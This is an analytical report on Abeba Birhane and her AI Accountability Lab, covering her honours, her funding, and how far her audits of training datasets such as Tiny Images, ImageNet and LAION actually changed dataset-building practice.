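# Abeba Birhane and the AI Accountability Lab: recognition, influence and critics

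## Birhane, the lab and the honours they have received

Abeba Birhane is an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who examines the image and text datasets that companies and universities use to train AI models. She leads the AI Accountability Lab, which she founded at Trinity College Dublin in November 2024. She became widely known in 2020, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) withdrew a popular image dataset after she and Vinay Prabhu, a machine-learning scientist, reported racist and misogynistic labels in it. Since then she has won research prizes, been named to TIME magazine's list of influential people in AI, and joined advisory bodies of the United Nations, the Irish government and the European Union. Her critics include people who build datasets, people in industry, and AI safety researchers, who worry mainly about losing control of very capable AI or about catastrophes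 it could cause.

### From cognitive science to auditing

Birhane completed a master's degree in cognitive science at University College Dublin in 2015 and stayed on for a doctorate. About halfway through it, her interest shifted to AI systems "that have real consequences on actual people in the real world", according to a profile by the MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy that helps fund the lab. The shift came partly from working among machine-learning researchers. She told TIME, in an interview quoted in Trinity News' *Trinity professor Abeba Birhane named to inaugural TIME100 AI List*, that she noticed how little attention they paid to their data, although a model's performance depended on it. An interviewer's introduction in C/Change's *What Machine Learning Assumes About the World* describes her thesis, which combined the two subjects, as a study of the pitfalls of automating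 human behaviour that involved criticising existing models and auditing large datasets.

She received her doctorate in 2022. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, gave her a fellowship for 2022 and 2023. By September 2023 she was its senior adviser on AI accountability and an adjunct assistant professor at Trinity College Dublin (Trinity College Dublin, *Professor Abeba Birhane named to TIME’s inaugural TIME100 AI list*, 2023). She is now an assistant professor at Trinity and a researcher at ADAPT, a publicly funded Irish centre for digital technology.

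### What a dataset audit is

A training dataset is the set of examples a machine-learning model learns from. A model that recognises objects needs labelled photographs, while one that draws pictures on request needs at least hundreds of millions of pictures paired with descriptions. Nobody writes that many descriptions specifically for training, so developers take them from the web.

The LAION datasets, which a German non-profit released from 2021 onwards, are the standard example. The builders start from a crawl, a stored copy of a vast number of web pages, and extract each image's address and alt text, the written description attached to an image mainly so that software can read it aloud to blind users. Much alt text describes the image badly. It may be a file name or a string of words that a shop chose to attract search engines. To remove the worst pairs, the builders use CLIP, an OpenAI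 model that turns the image and the text into two lists of numbers and scores how well they match. They discard pairs that score below a chosen threshold.

Another automatic classifier then attaches an NSFW ("not safe for work") label to images that are likely to be sexual or otherwise explicit. A labelled pair can stay in the collection, and whoever trains a model decides whether to leave it out. LAION distributes the links and alt text rather than the images. Its first release, LAION-400M, held about 400 million pairs. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with more than five billion, and its English part is called LAION-2B-en.

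At this size, no person looks at more than a small fraction of the material. The CLIP score only measures how well a caption matches its picture, so an insulting caption can score well, particularly when the model doing the scoring was itself trained on web data. These are reasons for a dataset audit, in which people who did not build a training dataset examine it to find out what it contains and what harm that could do. Auditors usually draw a sample or search for particular words, inspect the results by eye or with a classifier, and count what they find.

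The count of hateful content describes the dataset. Showing that this content makes a model behave badly requires tests on trained models. The two claims are easy to confuse, and the Mozilla Foundation makes them together on its page about Birhane's fellowship, *Senior Fellow, Trustworthy AI*. It reports that she found hateful content in LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, and that this content contributed to stereotyped output from the associated models.

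Birhane does not think an audit and clean-up would be enough. She told the Mozilla Foundation in another profile that such problems "are not just a matter of 'fixing' training data", because they have roots in history. Her example was the racist comparison of Black people to apes. She wants engineers to correct the labels and also to read the Black scholars who have written about its origins.

### The prizes

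Her early prizes went to particular pieces of work. The later ones mostly honour her public role.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Work honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Best paper | Black in AI workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference | Paper on relational ethics |
| 2020 | AI Innovation Award, computer vision | VentureBeat, a technology news site | Audit of large image datasets, with Vinay Prabhu |
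| 2021 | Hall of Fame | 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics | Work in AI ethics generally |
| 2022 | Distinguished Paper Award | FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing | Paper on the values in machine-learning research, with five co-authors |
| 2022 | Director's Prize | Lero, the Irish software research centre | Contribution as a doctoral or postdoctoral researcher |
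| 2023 | TIME100 AI | TIME | Research on bias in AI and audits of training data |
| 2025 | Woman of the Year, Innovation | *Irish Tatler*, a magazine | Founding and leading the lab |

In the 2019 paper, relational ethics means judging an automated system from the position of the people it affects most, instead of starting from an abstract definition of fairness. This idea explains a good deal about what Birhane later chose to audit.

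The FAccT award probably carries the most weight as a scholarly judgement, because specialists had to read the paper to award it. It was one of two that the conference gave to full papers that year (FAccT, *Distinguished Paper Award*). In the winning paper, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) took 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences and coded them line by line for what their authors presented as good. Only 15% explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm. The most common values included performance, generalisation and efficiency. FAccT attracts people who already care about the social effects of computing, so the prize is better evidence of Birhane's standing among them than of her standing in machine learning at large.

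Institutions cite Birhane's TIME listing more often than her other honours, though readers can learn the least about her findings from it. According to Jacobs's *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023), editors and reporters took recommendations from dozens of sources over several months, assembled hundreds of nominations, cut them to 100 and interviewed nearly everyone who remained. They wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies who were working on ethical questions, and innovators with a social purpose. Birhane appeared among the "Thinkers", according to Fana's *Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane among the TIME100 Most Influential People* (2023).

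That procedure does not involve checking results. A place on the list is good evidence that well-informed journalists saw Birhane as prominent in the debate over AI in 2023, but it cannot be evidence that she was right, because the list also included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about the dangers of AI, and the three disagree with one another. Jacobs calls the group a map of "relationships and power centers".

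The Wangari Maathai Impact Award, which sometimes appears alongside these honours, went to Birhane's colleague Hellina Hailu Nigatu, a postdoctoral researcher at the lab. She received it at an African machine-learning conference in Lagos in August 2026. According to the ADAPT Centre's *AIAL and ADAPT TCD Researcher Receives Wangari Maathai Impact Award 2026* (2026), the award recognised a year-long programme of research and mentoring for Ethiopian students investigating gender bias.

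### The advisory seats

Birhane served on the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which delivered its final report in September 2024. Accounts conflict on whether she still serves on the Irish government's AI Advisory Council. *Global influence in the mission for accountability in AI*, a profile by the state research funder Research Ireland, describes her as a current member, and the council's membership page still listed her in March 2026.

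Stronger evidence suggests that Birhane is no longer a member of the AI Advisory Council. The government set the council up in January 2024 for an initial two years, according to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council*, and when the department advertised two vacancies later that year, it gave the term as 2024–2025. Birhane's biography in the AI Accountability Lab's *People* refers to her membership in the past tense, as does the ADAPT Centre's *Trinity College Dublin & ADAPT’s Dr Abeba Birhane Elected* (2026), published in June. In August the minister, Peter Burke, described two of her colleagues as "former members" of the council in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026). Most likely her seat lapsed with the council's term, around the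 end of 2025, and nobody updated the pages that suggest otherwise.

The Irish post was modest. Members were unpaid, gave five to fifteen days a year and served as private individuals, according to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Call for Expressions of Interest*. Birhane's fellow members included a lawyer from OpenAI and a policy head from Amazon Web Services. The minister wanted a range of expertise, so Birhane's appointment shows little more than that the government thought her view worth hearing.

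In 2026 Birhane joined the Advisory Forum that the EU's AI Act requires. The forum includes academics, companies and civil-society groups, and it advises the European Commission and the member states on implementing the law. She is one of three members from Ireland.

### The lab: mission and money

The AI Accountability Lab opened on 28 November 2024 in Trinity College Dublin's School of Computer Science and Statistics. At the launch, Trinity explained why the lab was needed by citing cases from public services, including an algorithm for allocating donor livers in Britain's National Health Service that disadvantaged patients under 45, and a Danish child-protection tool that went into use without a formal evaluation. The lab studies deployed systems as well as datasets. It also studies how companies influence the rules meant to govern them, the theme of a 2026 paper on regulatory capture.

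On its home page, the AI Accountability Lab promises to put the public interest first, especially the interests of "the most marginalised and disenfranchised in society". It lists four aims. Almost any research group in the field could adopt two of them, informing policy with evidence and holding responsible bodies to account. Fewer would adopt the third, which is to "challenge and dismantle harmful technologies". The fourth is a future of "just and equitable AI". The lab traces some of the most persistent problems in AI to "oppressive capitalist structures".

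The AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (October 2026) reflects the same outlook. The statement argues that environmental harm, exploited labour, data extraction and concentrated power make "ethical" use of generative AI difficult and perhaps impossible, and that a researcher may reasonably refuse to use it at all.

This gives readers reason to check how the lab's researchers chose what to count, though it doesn't make any count wrong. For some studies, the researchers have published the data needed to do so.

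The lab started with just under €1.5 million from the AI Collaborative, Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation. Silicon Republic's *An expert group to keep AI accountable launched at Trinity* (2024) also reported this figure. The AI Collaborative and Luminate both trace back to eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, so the money came from two fortunes. MacArthur puts its contribution since 2024 at $400,000, roughly a quarter of the total if all of it was part of the launch grant.

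In June 2025 the lab won a further grant from the European AI & Society Fund to develop a "justice-oriented" method of auditing, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *News & Events*, which does not give the amount. This may be the "EU funding" mentioned in the ADAPT Centre's *Dr Abeba Birhane Named Among Irish Tatler’s 2025 Women of the Year* (2025), although the fund pools money from private foundations. Research Ireland also names the Bestseller Foundation and Britain's science ministry as partners, without giving sums. None of the funders it names is an AI company, which matters because the lab's members write about corporate influence on research.

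### What the lab has published

The most prominent of three studies that go beyond datasets concerns computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Pratyusha Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2025, but a first version had circulated in 2023, before the lab existed. They traced three decades of research papers to the patents that cite them, and counted five times as many papers leading to surveillance-enabling patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s. They also noticed that researchers often referred to people as "objects", which hid what the technology was for. Some of the fivefold rise must reflect the growth of the field, and a citation in a patent does not prove that anyone built the product. Still, the link between the research and surveillance appears across so much of the literature that it is hard to attribute to a few rogue firms.

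For the second study, Harshvardhan Pandit, a privacy researcher at the lab, Birhane and others examined the terms of use of six generative AI services from the position of a consumer in the EU. According to the summary on the AI Accountability Lab's *Our Work* page, they concluded that customers lack necessary information, are in a badly unequal position relative to the provider, and have duties that they "cannot materially fulfil without violating the terms". The paper appeared at FAccT in 2026 with its data and recommendations to the authorities for stronger consumer protection.

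The third, a 2026 preprint led by Maribeth Rauh, a former DeepMind research engineer, examines how AI companion apps attract people and keep them coming back. These apps offer users a simulated friend or partner. In their summary, the researchers call the apps' practices a "potential pathway" to emotional dependence and psychological harm. The word "potential" matters because an evaluation of the apps can't establish how their design affects users without evidence about the users themselves. The lab followed the preprint with a policy brief.

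It is harder to say what anyone outside the lab did with these studies. The only news report in the lab's list of recent publications, by the Brussels outlet Euractiv, is about a different project, on the training data summaries that the AI Act requires companies to publish. The policy work the lab lists for 2025 and 2026 consists of its own efforts to reach officials, through comments sent to the European Commission and signatures on joint letters. A changed rule, a regulator's inquiry or rewritten terms would be much better evidence of influence, and the lab claims none of these for the three studies.

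### Supporters and their ties

In its profile, the MacArthur Foundation calls Birhane a "cutting-edge AI evaluator" and the surveillance study "groundbreaking". The profile also quotes Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, who credits the lab with giving the field freedom to ask what research would look like if it served the public and "not just the bottom lines of a few tech giants". Zeerak Talat, who works on responsible machine learning at the University of Edinburgh, says in the profile that the lab "makes space for hope" and values it as a model of how people outside the industry can make their voices matter.

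All three have some connection to the lab or its views. MacArthur is judging work it funds. Talat co-wrote the regulatory capture paper with Birhane. Kak does not fund the lab and is not listed as an author on its recent papers, but her remark shows that she shares its view of the large technology companies. The heads of Trinity's computer science school and of ADAPT, which host the lab, also praised it at its launch.

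Kak and Talat know the field well and are no doubt sincere in praising the lab's purpose and independence, but neither vouches for a particular number. The only judgements from people with no stake in the lab come from prize committees and journal reviewers, who assessed single papers, most of which Birhane and her co-authors had begun before the lab opened.

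## What the dataset audits changed

Birhane's supporters have a good case that her work changed how people build datasets. In 2020, MIT withdrew a dataset that had been in use for more than a decade, in the same week that a news site alerted the university to her audit with Vinay Prabhu. The next year, the makers of ImageNet, the collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, blurred the faces in it, a remedy that Birhane and Prabhu had proposed in the same audit. In 2022, Google cited Birhane's audit of LAION-400M as one of its reasons for not releasing an image generator to the public. LAION built a new detector of sexual images for its next dataset, LAION-5B, and advised people to use the data only for research. It withdrew LAION-5B in 2023 and released a cleaned version in 2024.

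The dates and the makers' stated reasons don't support some of this credit. In the table, "direct cause" means the makers acted in response to an audit and probably would not have acted then without it. "Contributing cause" means the audit was one of several influences. "No shown effect" means the change had another known cause, or nothing ties it to the work of Birhane or her lab.

| Change | Role of the audits |
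|---|---|
| MIT withdraws Tiny Images, 2020 | Direct cause, together with the press |
| ImageNet drops 2,702 categories of people, announced 2021 | No shown effect: the decision came before the audit |
| ImageNet's makers blur faces, 2021 | Contributing cause, on thin evidence |
| Google withholds Imagen, 2022 | Contributing cause, by Google's own account |
| LAION adds a new NSFW classifier and advises research use only, 2022 | Probably a contributing cause |
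| LAION withdraws LAION-5B, 2023, and cleans it, 2024 | No shown effect: a Stanford report was the cause |
| AI companies publish summaries of their training data, 2026 | No shown effect so far: a legal deadline explains most of it |

### Tiny Images

Researchers at MIT and New York University built Tiny Images in 2006. They took nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words, and collected the pictures that search engines returned for each one. This produced 79 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, under about 76,000 labels. Because nobody removed the insults in WordNet, they became labels for photographs of people. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) identified the offensive categories and counted the pictures in a number of them. Nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with the N-word, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and other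 labels included "child molester" and "rape suspect".

The dataset's makers reacted quickly once the technology news site The Register told MIT about the labels. Antonio Torralba, one of the three professors responsible, apologised to The Register and said the team had taken the dataset offline to remove the offending material. In a statement on MIT's website, however, the makers said the withdrawal was permanent and asked people to delete their copies. They blamed an automated procedure that relied on WordNet's nouns, according to the text reproduced by The Next Web (2020). They also said manual inspection could not guarantee a clean dataset, because 80 million pictures were too many to check by hand and people often could not recognise what was in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

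That is a good reason for giving up on the pictures but a weaker one for giving up on the labels, since anyone can search a list of 76,000 words for slurs. MIT went further than Prabhu and Birhane had asked. They had wanted the makers to delete the offensive categories, as ImageNet's team had planned to do with its own.

Strong evidence links the audit to MIT's withdrawal of Tiny Images. Lero, the research centre where Birhane was working, called the decision a direct result of the audit, as one would expect from her employer. But Biderman and Scheirer, who had no part in the audit, also wrote in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) that it prompted the retraction. (They and VentureBeat both mention upskirt photographs in Tiny Images, but the ones that Prabhu and Birhane documented were in ImageNet.) More than 1,700 papers had cited the dataset by then, yet the slurs had remained.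 The press also deserves part of the credit. Prabhu and Birhane say in a footnote that the dataset's makers acted in response to coverage of the preprint.

The effect of the withdrawal is less clear. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small collections drawn from Tiny Images, are still used to test image-recognition methods. Their makers had relabelled the pictures, so the slurs were not carried over, but the collections still contain photographs that nobody had asked permission to use. ImageNet's own team used CIFAR-10 as a test in a paper at a leading conference in 2022. Copies of the full Tiny Images dataset also survived. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) cites a study of three retracted image collections, including Tiny Images, that other researchers kept using in hundreds of papers in the months after retraction.

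Birhane and her co-authors concluded from this that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because the underlying problems remain and outsiders can no longer study them. Of LAION-400M they wrote, "We do not believe that retraction is the right answer". Her admirers seldom mention this conclusion. Within 15 months, she had come to doubt the value of closing datasets, which is the clearest effect of her work.

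### ImageNet

ImageNet dates from 2009 and holds more than 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories, which also come from WordNet. The 2020 audit focused on the best-known part, about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories used in an annual competition. Only three of those categories are kinds of people, but many pictures of dogs, chairs or beer bottles also have people in them.

Prabhu and Birhane began their census with two programs that find faces and estimate each person's age and gender. One found 101,070 people in 83,436 pictures. The other, which made more false detections, found 132,201. By the first program's estimates, men outnumbered women by almost three to one, and the average age was 33 for men and about 26 for women. Prabhu and Birhane used these estimates even though they called guessing gender from appearance scientifically flawed.

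Next, an automatic classifier gave every picture an NSFW score, and the auditors averaged the scores within each category. They then grouped the categories by this average and by the estimated proportion of women. Bikinis, two kinds of swimsuit, miniskirts and brassieres stood out as a group with high scores and mostly young women. Five volunteers inspected the roughly 7,000 pictures in these categories by hand. They looked for pornography, exposed private parts, photographs taken up women's skirts and voyeuristic beach photographs, and kept a picture only if all of them agreed on the type. They ended with 61 pictures (62 in the paper's summary), including 24 beach photographs in the bikini category.

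The 61 pictures are a tiny share of the 1.3 million in the collection, but they are a minimum, because the volunteers looked at only a small part of it and one dissenting vote was enough to exclude a picture from the count. The percentage hardly matters for the women in the photographs. Prabhu and Birhane report that they could identify some of them by name, including teachers and medical professionals, using a face-matching search engine.

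ImageNet's makers had already begun a different clean-up. In an early 2020 conference paper, they judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive. After also discarding categories that no picture could properly illustrate, they thought only 158 worth keeping. The artist Trevor Paglen and the scholar Kate Crawford had drawn attention to the labels in 2019. Prabhu and Birhane cite the makers' paper as a model for others to follow, so their audit cannot have caused it. The order of events is easy to mistake because ImageNet (2021) announced only in March 2021 that it had removed 2,702 categories from the version on its website. Many people ignored the change, and later that year Birhane and colleagues complained that Google was still training new models on the unfiltered collection.

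Face blurring is a harder case. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran a face detector over the competition pictures and paid workers to correct its mistakes. They found faces in 243,198 pictures, nearly three times as many as the audit had found in a slightly smaller collection, so the audit had understated the problem. The team then trained recognition programs on blurred pictures. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, which removed the main practical objection to blurring.

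When the study came out, Birhane and Prabhu objected that it did not cite them. According to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*, they said they had tried several times to reach the ImageNet team, and that Prabhu had presented the ideas behind the audit in spring 2020 at an event that included Fei-Fei Li, one of ImageNet's creators. Olga Russakovsky, a co-author of the study, promised a citation. In the 2022 version, Yang and colleagues cite the audit on the exposure of people in the pictures and note that it suggested obscuring faces as one solution.

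So the team knew of the idea before it did the work, and it now acknowledges the precedent. But it added the citation after a complaint, which makes the citation poor evidence of its original motives. Blurring was also not new. Google was already using it on its street photographs by 2009, and Prabhu and Birhane themselves pointed to an earlier competition that used it. The audit probably added to the pressure, but no available evidence shows that it was decisive. ImageNet's announcement mentions neither the audit nor the 61 pictures, for which blurring faces is at best a partial remedy.

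### LAION-400M and Google's Imagen

Birhane's next audit examined LAION-400M, a dataset of images paired with whole captions. On 12 September 2021, she, Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe entered ordinary words into a search page that LAION had put online with the dataset. Queries such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "mummy" returned images from pornographic websites, and some results showed rape. Searches for "CEO" or "terrorist" returned stereotypes.

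The auditors anticipated the objection that a search page can misrepresent the dataset behind it, so they downloaded the captions and web addresses of all 413,871,335 pairs. Among the pairs whose captions contained a given word, they counted how many also had one of seven terms, such as "porn", "sex" or "hot", in the caption or address. They compared the results with LAION's own NSFW label.

| Word in caption | Matching pairs | Pairs that also had a listed term | Of these, pairs that LAION had labelled NSFW |
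|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 |

The test is crude, since an innocent caption can contain the word "hot", and the auditors called for better methods. But LAION had estimated that under 1% of the whole dataset was NSFW. Unless nearly all the matches for "Desi" were false positives, LAION's NSFW label missed most of the pornography where it was concentrated around particular groups of women.

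The auditors also showed that the CLIP filter could favor a sexist caption over an accurate one. They wrote two captions for a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The one that described her as an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one that described her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION discarded pairs that scored below 0.3, so it would have kept only the second. This is a single example that the auditors chose themselves, so it shows that the fault can occur but not how often it does.

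Google's response is the best documented of any company's. Its researchers introduced Imagen, a model that generates images from written descriptions, in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022). They had trained it on about 460 million image-text pairs from Google's own datasets and 400 million from LAION. In explaining why they would not release the model, they wrote that the results of the audit of LAION-400M by Birhane and her co-authors had contributed to their judgement that Imagen was "not suitable for public use".

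Google's researchers also gave other reasons for not releasing Imagen. People could use such a model for harassment and misinformation. In Google's tests, it favoured people with lighter skin, matched occupations to Western gender stereotypes, and drew people less convincingly than other subjects. The audit did influence the decision to wait, but any of these other reasons might have been enough for a cautious company in 2022, and Google has since released later versions of Imagen.

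Google trained BASIC, another of its models from the same period, on 6.6 billion pairs. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), Birhane and her co-authors complained that the 47-page paper about BASIC did not address dataset audits at all, even after three revisions. Nobody outside Google could examine BASIC's dataset. The audit of LAION-400M, and the embarrassment it caused, were possible because that dataset was open to inspection.

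LAION's builders responded mainly through their next dataset. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe a new classifier for sexual images, which flagged 3% of the collection, and another for other disturbing material such as violence and degradation. They strongly recommend using the data only for academic research, and they present the release as outsiders' first chance to audit and refine a dataset of this size. Each step addresses a complaint in the previous year's audit, so the audit very likely influenced them.

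The builders made only some of the changes their critics wanted. They tagged offensive pictures but left them in, so that researchers could study the problem and users could choose for themselves. They still selected pairs by CLIP score, and lowered the threshold for English to 0.28. Birhane and her co-authors had wanted a licence that limited the data to research, but the builders only recommended that limit, which is much weaker. Schuhmann and colleagues report that the developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator open to the public, had already trained it on parts of LAION-5B.

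### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online services, reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION then took the dataset down because of the illegal material. Birhane had found plenty of harmful content and stereotyped output, but her papers did not prompt the withdrawal. Some researchers now write as if they did. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) cite her work among the studies of these problems that, they say, led LAION to withdraw the dataset.

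Birhane had warned of something close to this two years earlier. In the 2021 audit, she and her co-authors described harmless photographs of schoolgirls whose alt text was full of terms that paedophiles search for. They also asked what rate of abuse images anyone would accept in a dataset of a billion pictures, and noted that 0.1% would mean a million images of children being assaulted. The 0.1% rate was hypothetical. The auditors did not identify or count such images, and their methods were not suited to doing so, because looking at the material is a crime in many countries.

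The clean-up used a different technique, which compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes, short codes computed from illegal images and web addresses already on file, so nobody had to open a picture. LAION did this with the Stanford group and two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. They removed 2,236 links as a result, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), which describes a dataset drawn from the cleaned version. That is about one pair in 2.6 million, far below the rate in Birhane's thought experiment, but this matching finds only images that the authorities already know about.

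LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs. Removing illegal links did little to address the main complaint in Birhane's audits, which was about how the data portray different groups of people. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues sampled about a million links from the research version of the new release and analysed the 79,902 usable faces they could retrieve. Both programs they used classified at least 57% of the faces as men and between 50% and 60% as White. An emotion classifier linked anger with men and happiness with women. These results are all machine guesses about faces, but the two programs produced the same general pattern.

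Some dataset builders have since become much stricter. The makers of *MONET* (2026), an open collection for training image generators, accepted pictures from LAION's English data only if they also appeared in a separate "safe" version of the new release, which removed 1.29 million pictures. They then ran three NSFW detectors and deleted any picture that at least one flagged, removing another 1.19 million. Finally, they checked by hand the 100 pictures most similar to a few known NSFW examples and found nothing more. Birhane had argued for combining several filters, but the first of these steps goes back to the child-abuse findings, and the description of the others doesn't connect them with her.

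### Grading the companies' own disclosures

All these audits depended on access to the data, which the largest AI companies do not give. *Article 53* of the EU's AI Act offers a partial substitute by requiring anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Birhane's lab has begun to grade these summaries.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), two researchers at the lab and one at Mozilla, designed the method. They give each summary one mark for transparency, based on whether the information is clear, complete and detailed enough, and another for usefulness, based on what a reader can do with it. For example, a photographer would need to know whether a company had collected pictures from a particular website before she could object.

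In March 2026 the lab could find summaries from only four providers, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries from 28 providers, and the lab had graded 64 of the summaries. It also listed 46 models that, in the lab's preliminary view, should have a summary but do not, including Imagen 4 Fast, a successor to the model that Google held back in 2022.

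Small European developers got the best marks. Two models from the French company Pleias got A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the Swiss public model Apertus got an A and an A+. OpenAI's summaries all got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic and Meta did about as well, Google slightly better, and Microsoft's Phi-4 came last with a D and an F. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published in August, describes the typical faults. Companies hid the summaries on obscure pages. They said they had used Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that LAION also drew on, without saying which edition, and none named the websites it had crawled itself, although the official template asks for this.

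The rise from four providers to 28 is probably due more to EU enforcement than to the lab. The EU began to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026 and can now fine companies that ignore it. The lab has shared its findings with the AI Office, the EU body in charge, which is investigating compliance, and its list of missing summaries would be an obvious place for an investigator to start. So far, there is no public sign that a company published or rewrote a summary because of a grade. In August the lab complained that DeepSeek and Tencent had published nothing, and by December both had published summaries. It made the same complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still on the list of models without a summary in December.

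## The dispute with dataset builders over scale and method

Dataset builders expect size to make up for a lot of bad data, while Birhane expects a larger scraped dataset to contain a larger share of hateful material and to produce worse models.

Birhane's evidence better supports her narrower argument that size is no substitute for checking what goes into a dataset. LAION-2B-en has a slightly higher rate of hateful captions than the smaller LAION-400M, but LAION also changed its filter between the two, so the comparison cannot show that size was the cause. In tests on trained models, more data made some results worse and others better.

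### What each side argues

Dataset builders favour alt text because it is nearly free, while careful captions are expensive. Google researchers made this argument in 2021 when they introduced ALIGN, a model trained on over a billion images with barely filtered alt text. They wrote that "the scale of our corpus can make up for its noise", a passage Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues quote in *Into the LAION's Den* (2023). The Google researchers tested this by comparing samples of their data with a cleaned collection of 3 million pairs. At equal size, the cleaned data produced a much better model, but the uncleaned data produced a better one when it had four times as many pairs. The test measured accuracy at recognising and retrieving images, so it could not show whether the model also learned to insult people from the extra data.

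LAION's members also made a case for openness. They set out to build a public counterpart to the secret dataset behind CLIP, so that outsiders could study this kind of data. They relied on filters and labels to deal with the worst material. LAION described its first NSFW label as cautious, more likely to flag a harmless picture than to miss an explicit one. It reported that the replacement, a classifier built for LAION-5B, correctly classified 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled pictures. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the pictures were explicit. The classifier flagged about 3% of LAION-5B, and if 3% of the pictures in a random sample were explicit, a classifier that flagged nothing would be right 97% of the time.

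Birhane also argues that cheap scraping leaves the expensive work of cleaning the data to outsiders, who usually have less money. In the 2021 audit, she and her colleagues pointed out that LAION had promised donors at least another billion pairs for every $5,000. Cleaning costs far more, and ImageNet's team had struggled to clean fewer than 15 million pictures. Birhane wants builders to filter captions as well as pictures, and to publish the scores of several detectors so that each user can choose a cut-off. Someone training a model to illustrate children's stories could then be stricter than someone generating stock photographs. But she accepts that filters can erase the language and experiences of marginalised people.

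Some dataset builders agree with much of this. In *DataComp*, a project for comparing ways of filtering web data, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) tested their own models on photographs of faces. The models misclassified 20.7% of Black men as women in one test, and the team took its results on faces as evidence that curation matters. The two sides still disagree about whether making datasets larger is harmful in itself.

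### Counting hateful captions

The main evidence on captions comes from *Into the LAION's Den*, an earlier version of which circulated as *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*. The auditors drew 100,000 captions at random from each of the 32 files in LAION-400M and each of the 128 in LAION-2B-en, for totals of 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions.

They ran these through pysentimiento, a free text-analysis program. Its hate-speech tool gives each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be hateful, aimed at a particular person or group, or aggressive. The Hate Content Rate (HCR) is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold *t*:

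HCR(*t*) = 100 × (number of sampled captions scoring above *t*) ÷ (number of sampled captions)

In the main comparison, a caption counts if any of its three scores is above 0.5.

| Dataset | HCR at 0.5 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.298% | 0.292% to 0.304% |
| LAION-2B-en | 0.344% | 0.341% to 0.347% |

The auditors report a 12% higher rate in the larger dataset, calculated from the nearest ends of the two intervals as (0.341 − 0.304) ÷ 0.304 ≈ 0.12. The averages differ by about 15%, so 12% is a conservative figure. Chance is an implausible explanation for the gap because the larger dataset had the higher rate at every threshold, and the rates for individual files clustered closely around each dataset's average.

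The gap is small in absolute terms, at about one extra flagged caption in every 2,200. When the Mozilla Foundation announced the findings, it said harmful content appeared at a "significantly higher rate — nearly 12%", which readers could easily mistake for the share of captions that were hateful. The totals differ more. The auditors estimate that LAION-400M contains about 1.2 million captions that would fail the test, and LAION-2B-en at least 7.9 million. Most of that increase would have occurred even at a constant rate, because LAION-2B-en is more than five times as large.

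The auditors also tested what LAION's new NSFW classifier misses. Among the LAION-2B-en pairs that it rated safe at the recommended cut-off, 0.24% still had a caption that scored as hateful. The filter removed roughly three in ten of the hateful captions. Some of the remaining captions described sexual violence against women but accompanied inoffensive pictures, so an image-only classifier cannot catch them. This practical finding holds whether or not size caused the rise.

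### Other explanations for the rise

The auditors concede that LAION's lowering of the CLIP cut-off from 0.30 to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en could explain some of the rise. They also suggest that LAION drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl as it expanded.

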